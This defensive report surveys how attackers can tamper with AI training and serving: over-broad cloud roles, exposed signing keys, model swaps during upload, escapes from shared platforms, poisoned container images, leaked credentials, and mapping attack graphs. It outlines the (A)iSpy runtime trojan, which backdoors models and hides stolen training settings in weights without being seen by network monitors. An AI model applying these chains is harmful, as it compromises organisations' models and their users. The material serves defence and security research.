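By default, AWS and Google Cloud audit logs record which identity created a job or changed a permission. They generally record changes to individual files in a bucket only if the customer has turned this on, so an intruder who edits the training data may leave fewer traces than one who edits the job definition. The recorded identity also doesn't always reveal the person responsible. If an intruder changes a file with credentials taken from the job, the log shows the change as made by the job's role, which may write to that bucket every day.

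An intruder who starts a new job is easier to spot. Elastic's *AWS SageMaker Execution Role Passed by Unusual Principal* describes an alert for SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. It goes off when someone who doesn't normally assign roles to SageMaker resources, such as training jobs, does so. The investigator can then check where the request came from and whether the role has more permissions than the person who assigned it. New employees and new pipelines also set off the alert.

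The effect of a change depends on when the intruder makes it. Poisoned data has no effect if the job has already read the clean version. Training may weaken a backdoor in the starting checkpoint, but a backdoor added to the finished weights doesn't go through that training.

### Why training jobs have broad permissions

A training job has to read whatever data its owner chooses, but the program that sets up the account runs before the owner has specified which buckets the job will use, so the easiest solution is to allow access to all of them. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* reported in 2025 that SageMaker's quick setup created a role that could read and write files in every bucket in the account. Ray, a program that spreads machine-learning work across many computers, created a role on AWS with full access to storage. Aqua explains that projects often grant such broad access to avoid breaking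 anything and to save users from selecting each bucket by hand.

According to Palo Alto Networks, the default SageMaker role also gave access to other Amazon services, including Glue, which processes data, and Lambda, which runs small programs on demand.

AWS narrowed the role's storage permissions after Aqua's report and emailed affected customers. SentinelOne's *Understanding Threat Vectors in Using Amazon SageMaker AI* notes that the change applies only to new roles. A company that set up SageMaker earlier keeps the broad permissions until somebody edits them. The Ray project had not replied to Aqua when Aqua published its findings.

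### From a notebook to the rest of the account

Many developers prepare and test their training code in a notebook, a web page where they write code and run it on a rented machine. Like a training job, a SageMaker notebook has a role. Any code that runs in the notebook, including malware in an imported package, can use that role's credentials.

Write access to every bucket is more dangerous than it sounds, because other cloud services keep their scripts and settings in buckets. Aqua's researchers demonstrated this with a malicious model on Hugging Face:

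1. A SageMaker user deploys the model.
2. SageMaker automatically runs a script that came with it. This happens even if the user has switched `trust_remote_code` off, because that setting controls only the Transformers library.
3. The script uses the SageMaker role to add hostile code to the Glue scripts stored in the account.
4. The next time Glue runs one of those scripts, the added code can steal the credentials of the Glue job.

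The permission used in the third step would also let the script overwrite training data or checkpoints anywhere in the account. Aqua describes another route to administrator rights, in which the intruder alters the templates a company uses to set up its cloud resources. This works only if someone with enough permissions later deploys from an altered template.

An intruder may not need to log in to the notebook. The security company Plerion (2025) shows that someone who can change a notebook's start-up settings can make it run their commands under its role the next time it starts.

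### Forged job files in SageMaker

SageMaker's Python toolkit protects some stored files with an HMAC, a short code calculated from the file and a secret key. Before loading a file, the job recalculates the code and rejects the file if the codes differ. The same key creates and checks the code, so anyone who knows the key can make a malicious file pass the check.

In 2026 researchers and AWS found three places where the toolkit exposed this key to people who had permission only to view a description:

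- NVD's *CVE-2026-1777 Detail*, an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, describes a key in the details of a training job. Someone who could also write to the job's output location might be able to plant files that would run the next time the job started.
- AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) describes a key in the details of deployed models. It adds that one component loaded model files without checking them at all, so an intruder who could write to the storage did not need the key.
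- AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026), published in September, describes a key in the definitions of pipelines, which are sequences of jobs. An intruder could use it to run code in another user's pipeline in the same account.

All these attacks require some access to the victim's account, which a stolen cloud key can provide. They also show that a file check may fail against an intruder if the compromised account stores the secret the check depends on.

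AWS has released fixes for all of them. In the September fix for version 3 of the toolkit, a private key stays on the user's computer, and the pipeline stores only a public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. Customers also have to rebuild or update affected models and pipelines, because updating the toolkit does not remove the exposed key from them.

### Weak permissions and strong identities on Vertex AI

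Google's Vertex AI lets users run training jobs from their own container images, on machines Google manages and under an identity Google creates. Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024, showed that this identity had far more access than the person who started the job. With only the permission to create training jobs, the researchers took over an identity that could read, write and delete every storage bucket in their project (Google Cloud's unit for grouping resources). They could also access every table in BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large datasets. A thief with one junior developer's credential could have used the same route to change another team's training data.

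In a separate attack, the researchers deployed a malicious model and used it to copy every other model deployed in their test project. They also obtained the adapters of fine-tuned language models, which Google's website did not let users export. The identity they used in this attack had read-only access, so they could steal models but not alter them.

Google fixed both problems, but *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) describes another way to reach the same training identity. Google attaches this identity to the main machine of any Ray cluster on Vertex AI. A user with the platform's read-only "Viewer" role could use Google's website to open a command window with full control of that machine. The user could then take the identity's credentials and use them to read and write data in storage and BigQuery. Google replied that the service was "working as intended", but passed the report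 to its product team. A company that gives someone the Viewer role may therefore also be letting them change its training data.

Unit 42's *Double Agents*, published in March 2026, found a similar problem with AI agents on Vertex AI. An agent's default identity could read every bucket in the customer's project. Google expanded its documentation and advised customers to create an identity for each agent, with only the permissions that agent needs. Google also confirmed that the default identity's credentials could not alter its production container images. An intruder could have used the default identity to copy training data but would have needed another credential to change it.

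### Swapping a model during upload

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) demonstrated an attack on Vertex AI that required no access to the victim's account. When a user uploaded a model without choosing a storage bucket, Google's Python toolkit built a bucket name from the project's identifier and region. It checked whether that bucket existed, but not who owned it. Hadad created the bucket in advance from a separate project, so the toolkit sent the victim's model there.

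A small program replaced the model file about 1.4 seconds after it arrived, and Vertex AI read the replacement a second later. The replacement was a pickle file that ran Hadad's code when the user deployed the model. The attack worked only if the victim's project did not yet have a default bucket in that region. Google added a random value to the bucket name on 31 March 2026 and an ownership check on 15 April. In February, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) had already reported a flaw with predictable bucket names in another part of Vertex AI.

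The same method could in principle have delivered a model with a backdoor. That would be harder, because the attacker would have about two seconds to alter a model they had never seen. They could prepare better if the owner later uploaded a similar version.

### Getting out of one customer's job

Cloud AI services run many customers' code on shared equipment, so the provider has to isolate customers from one another. Wiz's *SAPwned*, published in July 2024, tested that isolation on SAP AI Core, a service for training and running models. The researchers signed up as ordinary customers and started a job with their own code. A filter blocked most of the job's network traffic, but two settings that SAP had left open let the researchers bypass it.

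Several services on the internal network did not require a password. Six file stores contained customers' code and training data, sorted by customer number. A program that installs software on the cluster revealed credentials for reading and changing SAP's internal container images. The researchers then used that program to give themselves administrator rights over the whole cluster.

As administrators, the researchers could read the keys that customers had stored for their own accounts on AWS and other services. An attacker could have used those keys to move from SAP's service into the customers' clouds. Wiz says an attacker with this access could also have tampered with customers' data and the output of their models. The researchers did not do so, and no customer data was compromised.

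SAP fixed the first flaw 22 days after Wiz reported it in January 2024. Wiz got around the fix 12 days later using two new flaws, and SAP had fixed all the reported flaws by 15 May.

Ben-Sasson and Riancho, also of Wiz, found a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which many AI providers use to give containers access to graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training. An attacker could use the flaw, through a specially made container image, to reach the files of the machine running the container. At the AI hosting company Replicate, the researchers reached a shared database through which they could have read or interfered with other customers' requests. At DigitalOcean, they obtained credentials for a cluster of more than 700 machines, with access to customers' models, source code and secrets. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.16.2. The next section covers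 attacks that replace another customer's image.

### A trojan in the training software

An intruder can also subvert training without touching the data or the training script, by changing the runtime, the software that performs the calculations. Runtimes often accept extensions that make training faster on particular chips. For *(A)iSpy* (2026), Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues built a malicious extension for the widely used ONNX Runtime. It can read and change gradients, the numbers calculated at each training step that determine how to adjust each weight.

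The main attack plants a backdoor in an image-recognition model:

1. The victim installs the extension from a public package registry.
2. The attacker adds an image to a public dataset that the victim uses. The image contains a visible trigger and a faint hidden pattern.
3. During training, the extension checks each image for the hidden pattern.
4. When it finds the pattern, it enlarges the image's effect on the weights and repeats that effect in later steps.
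5. After training, the attacker uses the visible trigger to set off the backdoor.

With the extension, a single poisoned image made the backdoor work more than 97% of the time on three standard image collections. Without it, so little poison had almost no effect. Rahaman and colleagues say that conventional backdoors need poison in 5 to 10% of the data, but the experiments with 250 poisoned documents show that simple backdoors in language models need far less. The extension may therefore help an attacker less with language models than with image models.

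The extension can also steal the training settings, which may have taken a company weeks of computing time to find. It hides them in the weights of the finished model, or trains the model to reveal them through code words in its answers. The attacker recovered the settings without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset. The extension opens no network connection of its own, so a monitor looking for unusual outgoing traffic would not notice the theft.

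None of the five malware scanners tested flagged the extension. This is limited evidence that such trojans are hard to detect, because the scanners' public rules don't cover them and someone could write a rule now that the method is known. The more lasting problem is that a package's signature identifies its publisher but doesn't show what the package does during training. Someone who steals the publishing token of a real runtime extension could release a trojan under its trusted name.

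The attack also depends on how much access the runtime gives extensions. ONNX Runtime's training mode gives them broad access to gradients and weights. PyTorch allows similar access only through specific functions. An extension for NVIDIA's TensorRT, which runs finished models, receives only the inputs to its own operation.

### Real attacks on Ray clusters

Criminals have broken into many machines that run AI work without needing stolen credentials. Ray accepts jobs without a password from anyone who can reach its control page over the network. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* records that Ray's makers dispute that this is a flaw, because they intend Ray only for strictly controlled networks. Many owners have nevertheless left their clusters open to the internet. According to SC Media, the dispute left some of them unaware that they had a problem.

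The first ShadowRay campaign ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and targeted education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organisations, among others. Oligo Security, which discovered it, found that attackers had controlled some machines for at least seven months. Oligo's researchers warned that intruders with this access could steal models or tamper with them during training, but they did not report an altered model.

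The attacks returned in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign that spread by itself from one cluster to the next. The attackers used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, steal data and flood websites with traffic, according to FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025). BeyondMachines reports that more than 230,000 Ray servers were open to the internet, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. The number actually compromised is likely to be much smaller.

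Nobody has reported an altered model in either campaign, and the attackers could make money from mining without changing a model. But an owner who doesn't notice an intruder for seven months could easily also miss a change to the weights.

### The intern at ByteDance

The best-known case of someone sabotaging a company's model training involved an insider with legitimate access rather than stolen credentials. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project.

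ByteDance said the interference did not affect its commercial products or its large language models. Chinese social media posts and press reports had claimed that the sabotage disrupted more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars, but the company said these claims were exaggerated. According to other rumours, the intern planted code in shared model files, but ByteDance has not confirmed the method. The press reported in November that the company was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

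ByteDance had an interest in making the damage look small, and no outsider has published an investigation. But its statement establishes that somebody deliberately interfered with a training run. Smith and Ingram point out that an attacker may simply want to slow an AI system down or make it less accurate. Such sabotage can be hard to recognise because training runs also fail or give poor results for ordinary reasons.

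### What researchers have shown and what attackers have done

| Step | Shown by researchers | Seen in real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Explore a cloud account with stolen credentials | Yes, on several services | Yes, after the March LiteLLM attack |
| Run unauthorised code on machines used for AI work | Yes, on SAP AI Core, Vertex AI and SageMaker | Yes, in both ShadowRay campaigns |
| Disrupt a training run | Yes, with *(A)iSpy* | Yes, by an insider at ByteDance |
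| Change other people's training data | Researchers gained the access but did not use it | No reported case |
| Replace a finished model before deployment | Yes, in Hadad's test on Vertex AI | No reported case |
| Plant a backdoor during training | Yes, in laboratory experiments | No reported case |

None of these demonstrations covers the whole path from a stolen cloud key to a trained model with a backdoor. The cloud researchers stopped after showing that they could write to the data, and Rahaman and colleagues began with an already compromised runtime. Anyone with write access to a bucket can carry out the missing step, which is to put poisoned files in it. An attacker would still have to design poison that works on the victim's model and survives the rest of its training.

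## How does a poisoned container image reach training and serving systems?

Machines that train and serve models usually start by pulling a container image from a registry, without anyone inspecting the image first. An attacker who can push images to that registry can run code on those machines without breaking into them. The poisoned Trivy and LiteLLM images carried credential stealers, but a poisoned image can also contain altered training software or an altered model.

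### From a push to a running job

An image is a stack of layers. Each layer records one change to the file system, such as an added file or a new setting (de Oliveira and Fiser, *Exposed Container Registries*). When a developer updates the image, only the changed layers need replacing. A file called a manifest lists the image's layers by their digests.

An image normally reaches a running job in four steps:

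1. A build pipeline creates the image and pushes its layers and manifest to the registry.
2. The registry points a tag at the manifest. If the tag already exists, it now leads to the new image instead of the old one.
3. A training job, a serving cluster or another pipeline requests the image by name. This happens when a job starts, when a replacement machine takes over from a failed one, or when a busy service adds capacity.
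4. The machine downloads any layers it doesn't already have and starts the program inside.

An attacker with push rights takes the pipeline's place in the first step. The other steps then work as usual.

### The same job, pulled by tag and by digest

Suppose a company keeps its training image under the tag "stable". It runs two jobs that differ only in how they request the image: one uses the tag, and the other uses the digest of image A, which the company has tested. An attacker with a stolen registry login pushes image B under the same tag.

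| Day | What "stable" points to | Job that pulls by tag | Job that pulls by A's digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Image A | Runs A | Runs A |
| Tuesday, after the attack | Image B | Runs B | Runs A |
| Wednesday, after the company restores the tag | Image A | Runs A, unless the machine reuses a saved copy of B | Runs A |

The first job requests the image by name only, so the registry returns whatever manifest currently has that name. The second job requests a manifest by its digest, and the machine recalculates the digest after the download to confirm that it matches. The manifest contains the layers' digests, so the machine can check the layers too. The attacker cannot give image B the digest of image A. If the stolen login also permits deletion, they could delete image A, but the second job would then fail instead of running the attacker's code.

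Saved copies can delay both the attack and the recovery. Kubernetes normally reuses an image that is already on the machine, unless the tag is "latest" or the owner has set it to check the registry every time. A machine with a saved copy of the clean image A might therefore escape the attack on Tuesday, while one that saved the poisoned image B could still run it on Wednesday.

One such attack hit KICS, a tool from the security company Checkmarx for finding mistakes in configuration files. According to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026), an attacker logged in to Docker Hub with valid Checkmarx credentials at about 12:35 UTC on 22 April 2026. The attacker moved five existing tags to malicious images and created two new tags. One of the five was "v2.1.20", so users who chose that version were no safer than those who pulled "latest". The altered tool still scanned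 files, but it also sent the attacker the results, which often contain credentials.

Docker noticed the new image within about half an hour. The image matched no release in Checkmarx's source code, and its provenance pointed to a different repository created the day before. A later conference talk, WeAreDevelopers' *How Docker caught a supply chain attack in 83 minutes*, gives a longer time, perhaps because it includes the response. Docker restored the repository and advised users to pull by digest. It also told them to delete the malicious images from build machines and mirrors, because pulling a clean image does not remove a saved malicious one.

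A digest covers only what is inside the image. *Uncontained Danger* (Tsoukaladelis, Perdisci and Nikiforakis, 2025) points out that attackers can also exploit the outside resources an image depends on. For example, if a serving image downloads the newest version of a model each time it starts, an attacker who can publish a new version can change the model being served without changing the image's digest.

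### Flaws that give away push rights

Attackers can also get push rights through a flaw in the registry. *Docker Hub Security Advisory* (Lechner, 2026) describes one that existed from August 2024 until 30 September 2026. Docker Hub lets users convert a personal account into an organisation and name another user as its owner. The conversion transferred the account's access tokens, unchanged, to the new owner without the new owner's consent.

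An attacker could create an account, make a token, and then convert the account, naming the victim as its owner. The attacker kept the token, which then let them push, pull and delete images as the victim, within the token's scope. This worked even if the victim's own credentials were secure. Docker fixed the flaw less than four hours after researchers reported it and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Fixes Critical Two-Year-Old Hub Flaw* (2026).

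In November 2026 Red Hat fixed two critical flaws in Quay, its registry software. The Hacker News' *Critical Red Hat Quay Flaw* (2026) reports that one let attackers read and overwrite every private image in a registry, and the other let them steal other customers' robot tokens, which are credentials for automated programs. Pulling images by digest would have protected users from an overwritten image, provided they had recorded the digest beforehand.

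### Why machine-learning images are valuable targets

Most teams build their container images on a base image that somebody else maintains. Machine-learning teams often choose one that already contains NVIDIA's GPU software and a framework such as PyTorch. These images can take up several gigabytes and are awkward to assemble, so many projects share the same few.

*Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) found that 113 of Docker Hub's roughly 12.7 million repositories accounted for 60.6% of all downloads. Users had pulled Alpine, a small general-purpose base image, 11.8 billion times directly and about 71 billion times as part of other images. A flaw in zlib, a common compression library, was present in at least 1.1 million images built on affected base images.

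Those figures are for accidental flaws, which had years to spread. A malicious change to a base image spreads more slowly, because it enters another team's image only when that team rebuilds. But the rebuilt image comes from the team's own pipeline and has a new digest, which the team may record as trusted. To prevent this, the team has to pin the base image by digest as well as the finished image.

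A running machine-learning container also has unusually valuable access. It may have expensive GPUs, which a criminal can use to mine cryptocurrency or run models. And it usually runs under its job's cloud identity, so an attacker who poisons one image may be able to attack cloud training without stealing more credentials.

Some teams include the model in the image so that a serving container can start without a separate download. Anyone who can replace such an image can also replace the model's weights. MITRE includes this possibility in its definition of a container-registry attack.

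Registries increasingly also store models separately from container images. The Open Container Initiative's common standards for images and registries allow a registry to hold other kinds of files, called artifacts. Docker's Model Runner, a tool for running language models, packages models as artifacts and can pull them from Docker Hub. Like images, these artifacts have tags and digests. An attacker whose login can push to every repository in such a registry can therefore change both the serving program and the model it loads, even though they are packaged separately.

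### Exposed registries and the case AML.CS0028

Many registries let strangers push images without a credential. In Trend Micro's *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser searched the internet and found 8,817 registries that were meant to be private but required no login. Of these, 6,259 (71%) appeared to accept new images from anyone.

The researchers inferred this from how the registries responded to different types of web request, without pushing anything. An independent researcher pushed harmless images to 3,719 of 4,569 open registries, or 81%. The two searches covered different sets of registries, but the second result makes the 71% figure credible.

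Oliveira and Fiser examined 3,579 registries more closely. They found 480 AI-related images containing 1,453 different models. Their 2023 search had found no such images. Nearly half the models were in the ONNX format, which has no built-in way to verify who made a file or whether somebody has changed it. Some registries belonged to companies that sell AI surveillance systems to cities, and held models for recognising faces and detecting traffic violations.

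The researchers demonstrated an attack in their own mock-up. They pulled an image from an open registry, took out its ONNX model and changed some of the model's values. They then put the model back and pushed the image to the registry. Any system that pulled the image by tag would have received the altered model.

This work became case AML.CS0028 in the ATLAS catalogue. PromptRiskDB's *AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack* correctly labels the case an exercise. Only the open registries were real, although Trend Micro's announcement calls the case a "real-world data poisoning attack". PromptRiskDB also gives a total of more than 20,000 downloaded images, which seems to come from the team's earlier study. In that study, de Oliveira and Fiser downloaded 20,503 images from 197 registries.

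The researchers say they found the surveillance companies' registries before attackers used them. That is hard to confirm for registries that do not require a login. It is also unclear how many of the 6,259 writable registries supply images to working systems, since some may hold only tests or abandoned projects.

### The shared registry at Hugging Face

A provider's customers can have access to a registry that is closed to the internet. In 2024 Wiz found such a registry behind Hugging Face's Spaces service, where a user supplies a Dockerfile (a list of instructions for building an image) and Hugging Face builds and runs the image.

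The researchers first wrote a Dockerfile that ran their code when the finished container started. That environment was well isolated, so they moved the code to an instruction that runs during the build. The build machine was connected to an internal registry where Hugging Face stored the built images, including other customers'. The registry's permissions were so broad that the researchers could have downloaded or overwritten every image in it.

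An attacker with only an ordinary account could have replaced the software behind other customers' applications. Those customers could not have prevented this by protecting their own tokens, because the attack did not use them.

Wiz recommended that providers require a login even for internal registries and limit what each user can reach. Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the problem and began using Wiz's commercial tools to look for similar mistakes.

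In the same study, the researchers uploaded a pickle model containing their own code and ran it through Hugging Face's Inference API, which also runs other customers' models. The code ran in a container on a Kubernetes cluster in Amazon's cloud. From there it could contact the metadata service, an internal address where a cloud machine gets its credentials.

Those credentials belonged to the machine, which had more access than the container. The researchers used them to get a credential for the cluster and read secrets that could have given them further access to it. A poisoned image running there could have done the same. Wiz recommended a setting that stops containers from reaching the metadata service.

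### How images leak the next credential

Images often contain credentials, so an attack can start at a registry as well as reach one later. *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk* (Morag, 2025) describes a common mistake in which developers keep passwords and keys in a settings file while they work, then copy the whole project folder into the image. Deleting the file in a later build step does not remove it from the earlier layer, which anyone who can pull the image can open.

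*Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (Pagani and Ivanov, 2026) gives the most recent count. Pagani and Ivanov scanned every tag, not just the latest, in more than 90,000 selected Docker Hub accounts, including popular publishers, large companies and the personal accounts of those companies' developers. They processed each shared layer only once, which reduced the data from 3.6 petabytes to 350 terabytes. They found 98,816 strings that looked like secrets, tested the types they could check with a harmless request to the provider, and confirmed 199 working credentials.

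This is far below the more than 100,000 valid secrets that GitGuardian's *Fresh From the Docks* found in late 2024. GitGuardian scanned 15 million images but skipped very large layers containing models, according to Cloud Native Now's *Fresh Secrets From The Docks*. The table compares these scans with those by Morag and by Kapelinski and colleagues.

| Scan | What it covered | What looked like a secret | What the researchers confirmed |
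|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian, late 2024 | 15 million images | About 1.18 million different secrets | More than 100,000 valid |
| Morag, November 2025 | One month of uploads | Keys in 10,456 images | No separate total |
| Kapelinski and colleagues, 2026 | The latest image from each of 52,895 heavily used repositories | At least one match in 76.9% of images | 3 plausible credentials in a sample of 1,100 matches |
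| Pagani and Ivanov, 2026 | More than 90,000 accounts | 98,816 different strings | 199 valid |

The scans cannot show whether leaks are becoming more or less common, because they covered different images and used different checks. The number of raw matches is a poor measure of leaks. Kapelinski and colleagues found that most false matches were checksums and operating-system data, and in the scan by Pagani and Ivanov, more than 50,000 of the strings came from seven files. Pagani and Ivanov's total of 199 is a minimum, since they could test only some types of credential, and a key that had expired by the time of testing may have worked when the image first appeared.

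Of the 199 working credentials, 81 were for AI services: 54 for OpenAI, 23 for Hugging Face and 4 for Anthropic. Another 29 were GitHub tokens. The tests usually could not show what a credential permitted, so it is unknown how many of the Hugging Face tokens could change a model. Pagani and Ivanov investigated some of the leaks further and found that two GitHub tokens could change source code or pipeline instructions in Apache Software Foundation projects, and that other tokens gave access to a company's private registry of Python packages.

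Morag found a GitHub token with full administrative rights in a container image from a company that adapts AI models for its customers. A thief could have used the token to change the company's code, pipelines and packages, and through them its customers' systems. About a quarter of the developers in Morag's study removed an exposed secret within a day or two, but most of those developers did not revoke it.

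A key leaked in a public container image can be used within seconds, so responding within a day would be too late. *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Markovic, 2026) reports an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University. They published 300 images containing decoy keys on eight public registries, without advertising them. In the first round of 100 images, all on Docker Hub, the median time before somebody used the Amazon keys was 51 seconds, and the shortest was 7.86 seconds. Every key had been tried within 15 minutes.

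Nobody ran any of those 100 images. The researchers believe that bots watch for new uploads, read the build history to guess which layers contain credentials, and download only those layers. Because the bots act quickly, short-lived credentials also offer less protection. Pagani and Ivanov found that some pipelines copy their own temporary tokens into an image and publish it before the job ends, so a bot may have time to use a token that a later scan would find expired.

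Limiting a key's scope worked better in the Stony Brook experiment. The bots' operators emptied the accounts behind unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys, sometimes after waiting weeks. According to Markovic, they never used the restricted keys to run a model.

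## How can a defender map the chains?

A defender can trace how one stolen credential leads to another by drawing an attack graph. Each point in the graph is a system or credential, and the arrows from it show what an intruder could reach next. Most of the information needed is already in permission settings, pipeline files and job definitions. But different teams usually manage these, so they may all miss that an intruder who steals a token from one laptop could change the model that customers use.

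It is quickest to start from the released model and work backwards, because a developer's laptop can hold dozens of credentials and many of them lead nowhere near a model:

1. List everything the organisation releases.
2. For each item, trace back everything that can change it.
3. List every credential that can write to each of those points.
4. Record where people and programs keep each credential.
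5. Draw the attack graph.
6. Mark each arrow as seen in attacks, shown in research or assumed.
7. Find the smallest set of arrows whose removal cuts every path to a release.

### From the release back to the laptop

The company in the earlier example, which trains an open model further on its support conversations, releases at least a model on the Hub and a container image that serves it. Each needs its own entry, because different credentials may control them, as they did for LiteLLM's package and image in March.

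To trace an item back, the team asks what else someone could alter to change it. The model comes from a training job, which depends on data, code, a starting checkpoint and a container image. The image depends on a base image and packages. The Coalition for Secure AI's risk paper works well as a checklist because it divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure and lists threats to each. It includes targets that are easy to forget, such as the code that evaluates the finished model and the checkpoints of a run in progress. An insider could alter a recent checkpoint and then force the job to restart from it.

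The map should include tools that run in the pipeline, even if no part of them ends up in the product, as Trivy's role in the March attack shows. It should also include the settings that protect other points, such as a rule that a second person must approve each change, because somebody has permission to turn that rule off.

A defender can usually trace a chain only until it reaches another organisation. A company that uses Trivy cannot list Aqua Security's credentials, but it can record Trivy as a place where an attack might begin. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) represents organisations as points in a graph and their dependencies as links, and examines loops in which organisations depend on each other. Such a map can show that several of a company's suppliers rely on the same firm, but not which of the company's own tokens would let an intruder in.

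For the third step, the team should export the permissions from each service instead of asking people what they have access to. The list should include automated accounts and the identities of training jobs as well as people, and it should cover indirect access, such as the right to grant permissions or edit a pipeline's instructions. A role's name doesn't reliably show what the role allows, since researchers found that a "Viewer" on Vertex AI could end up changing training data.

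The result might look like this for the example company:

| Point that an intruder could change | Credential that can write to it | Where the company keeps the credential |
|---|---|---|
| Model repository | A developer's write token | A settings file on the laptop |
| Source repository and pipeline instructions | The developer's GitHub login | The laptop |
| Container registry | A registry login with push rights | The pipeline's stored secrets |
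| Definition of the training job | A cloud key | A credential file on the laptop |
| Training data and checkpoints | The same cloud key, or the training job's own identity | The laptop, or any machine running the job |
| Rule that requires review of changes | An organisation owner's token | Wherever the owner last used it |

The last column lets a defender use the list of permissions to map attacks. Three of these credentials are on one laptop, so malware there may be able to steal all three. The last row will often be the hardest to fill in. At LiteLLM, that credential was in an experimental agent platform, where few people would think to look.

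### Drawing and marking the arrows

A defender can draw most of the arrows from the inventory. These arrows lead from the laptop to each credential stored there, from each credential to whatever it can change, and from each of those points to whatever fetches from it. For example, an arrow leads from a container registry to the training job that pulls its image.

Some steps need more than one credential. LiteLLM's October release needed two engineers' tokens, one to start it and one to approve it. The graph should show that the attacker needed both, because two separate arrows would suggest that either token was enough.

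A team can use the evidence labels in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue for the sixth step. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "realized" means attackers have used the technique, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic AI system, and "feasible" means it has worked in academic research. The team can mark an arrow as seen in attacks if its technique is "realized", and as shown in research if the technique has either of the lower labels. Any arrow without evidence counts as assumed until somebody tests it.

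The labels can be out of date. PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS lists overwriting container images as only "demonstrated", although attackers replaced images of Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM in 2026. The labels also describe a technique in general, so a "realized" technique may be impossible at a particular company because its token is read-only. It is a mistake, though, to delete an arrow just because nobody has reported such an attack. Nobody has reported someone using a stolen token to alter an established model, but the token permits it, so the arrow stays on the map.

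The final step is to decide where to cut the chains. On a small map, a person can list every path and look for arrows that several paths share. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) shows why this is better than fixing problems one at a time. The paper describes AI agents that test a network's security by looking for chains of weaknesses. In its example network, one easy fix left parallel routes open, while repairing the service that issues certificates blocked more routes. A scanner rated the first weakness in one chain only "Medium", but the whole chain was critical. Severity ratings for single flaws can therefore lead a team to fix the wrong ones first.

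### What the catalogues add

Cunningham and Dotter report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026) that ATLAS now has monthly releases. Version 5.0.0, from September 2025, had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. By August 2026, EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques, and 57 case studies. Articles that name a particular version, such as Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* (version 5.4.0, from February 2026), soon become outdated. A team that uses ATLAS identifiers on its map should record the release date of the version they came from.

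ATLAS provides names for the AI-specific arrows and evidence that they are possible. In June 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI criticised ATLAS and similar frameworks for concentrating on deployed models and paying too little attention to the development pipeline. However, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) calls ATLAS the most comprehensive catalogue it reviewed for attacks on models and the supply chain. Both can be right, since ATLAS grew between the two reviews and even the most comprehensive catalogue may have gaps.

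ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue, covers attacks on ordinary computer systems, such as stealing credentials and staying in a network. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20 appeared on 13 October 2026 and lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company systems. It also has 703 detection strategies, which help defenders decide where to watch for an intruder. This version added some AI-related techniques, but ATLAS covers poisoned data and models in more detail. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends using ATLAS for the AI-specific steps of an exercise and ATT&CK for the steps around them, such as credential abuse. That division suits these chains because most of their early steps are ordinary intrusions.

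AATMF, the source of the four attack names, is less useful for drawing the map. Only one of its 15 tactics concerns the supply chain, and much of the rest covers manipulating models through prompts. But it includes detection signatures and response playbooks, which a team could use once the map shows where they are needed.

None of these catalogues shows which credential would let an attacker move from one technique to the next. ATLAS has separate entries for a compromised supply chain and an overwritten container image, but a company is exposed to that combination only if the first attack yields a credential that can push images. That depends on the company's own permissions, so no public catalogue could include it.

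ATLAS case studies come closer, because they list techniques in sequence. Trend Micro describes its exercise with open registries as the first ATLAS case study of an attack on AI infrastructure through the cloud and containers. But the case study records the route through one mock-up, and a company's registry may have different permissions. Teams can diagram their own sequences with Attack Flow, a MITRE tool that turns evidence from an incident into a connected diagram, according to MITRE CTID's *Blog Posts*.

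The catalogues are also weak at linking these attacks to defences. MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defensive techniques, has pages for overwritten container images and published poisoned models, but neither page yet defines any "artifacts", the files and systems D3FEND uses to connect an attack to countermeasures.

### What bills of materials add

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and their versions. Developers cannot realistically track every package that their packages depend on, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends automating the work with SBOMs, SLSA and GUAC. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for secure builds and for recording how each file was made. GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition) combines such records into a searchable graph.

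A bill of materials for AI has to cover data and models too. The Coalition's paper recommends a manifest that gives each data source's version, origin and checksum, how much of it the training used, and every change made during preparation. The team should also record the starting models and the versions of the software used in each run. For a deployed application, the paper recommends listing filters, document-search systems, connected tools and the permissions between them.

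These records make the second step of the mapping method much faster. When a package is reported compromised, the team can also search them for every model whose training used it.

But an ordinary bill of materials lists what is in the product, and an attacker may get in through something outside it. A complete list of the components in the LiteLLM package would not have included Trivy, which ran only in the pipeline, or shown that Trivy could read the PyPI token. Only the Coalition's broader recommendation, to document permissions and trust relationships, comes close to the third and fourth steps of the method.

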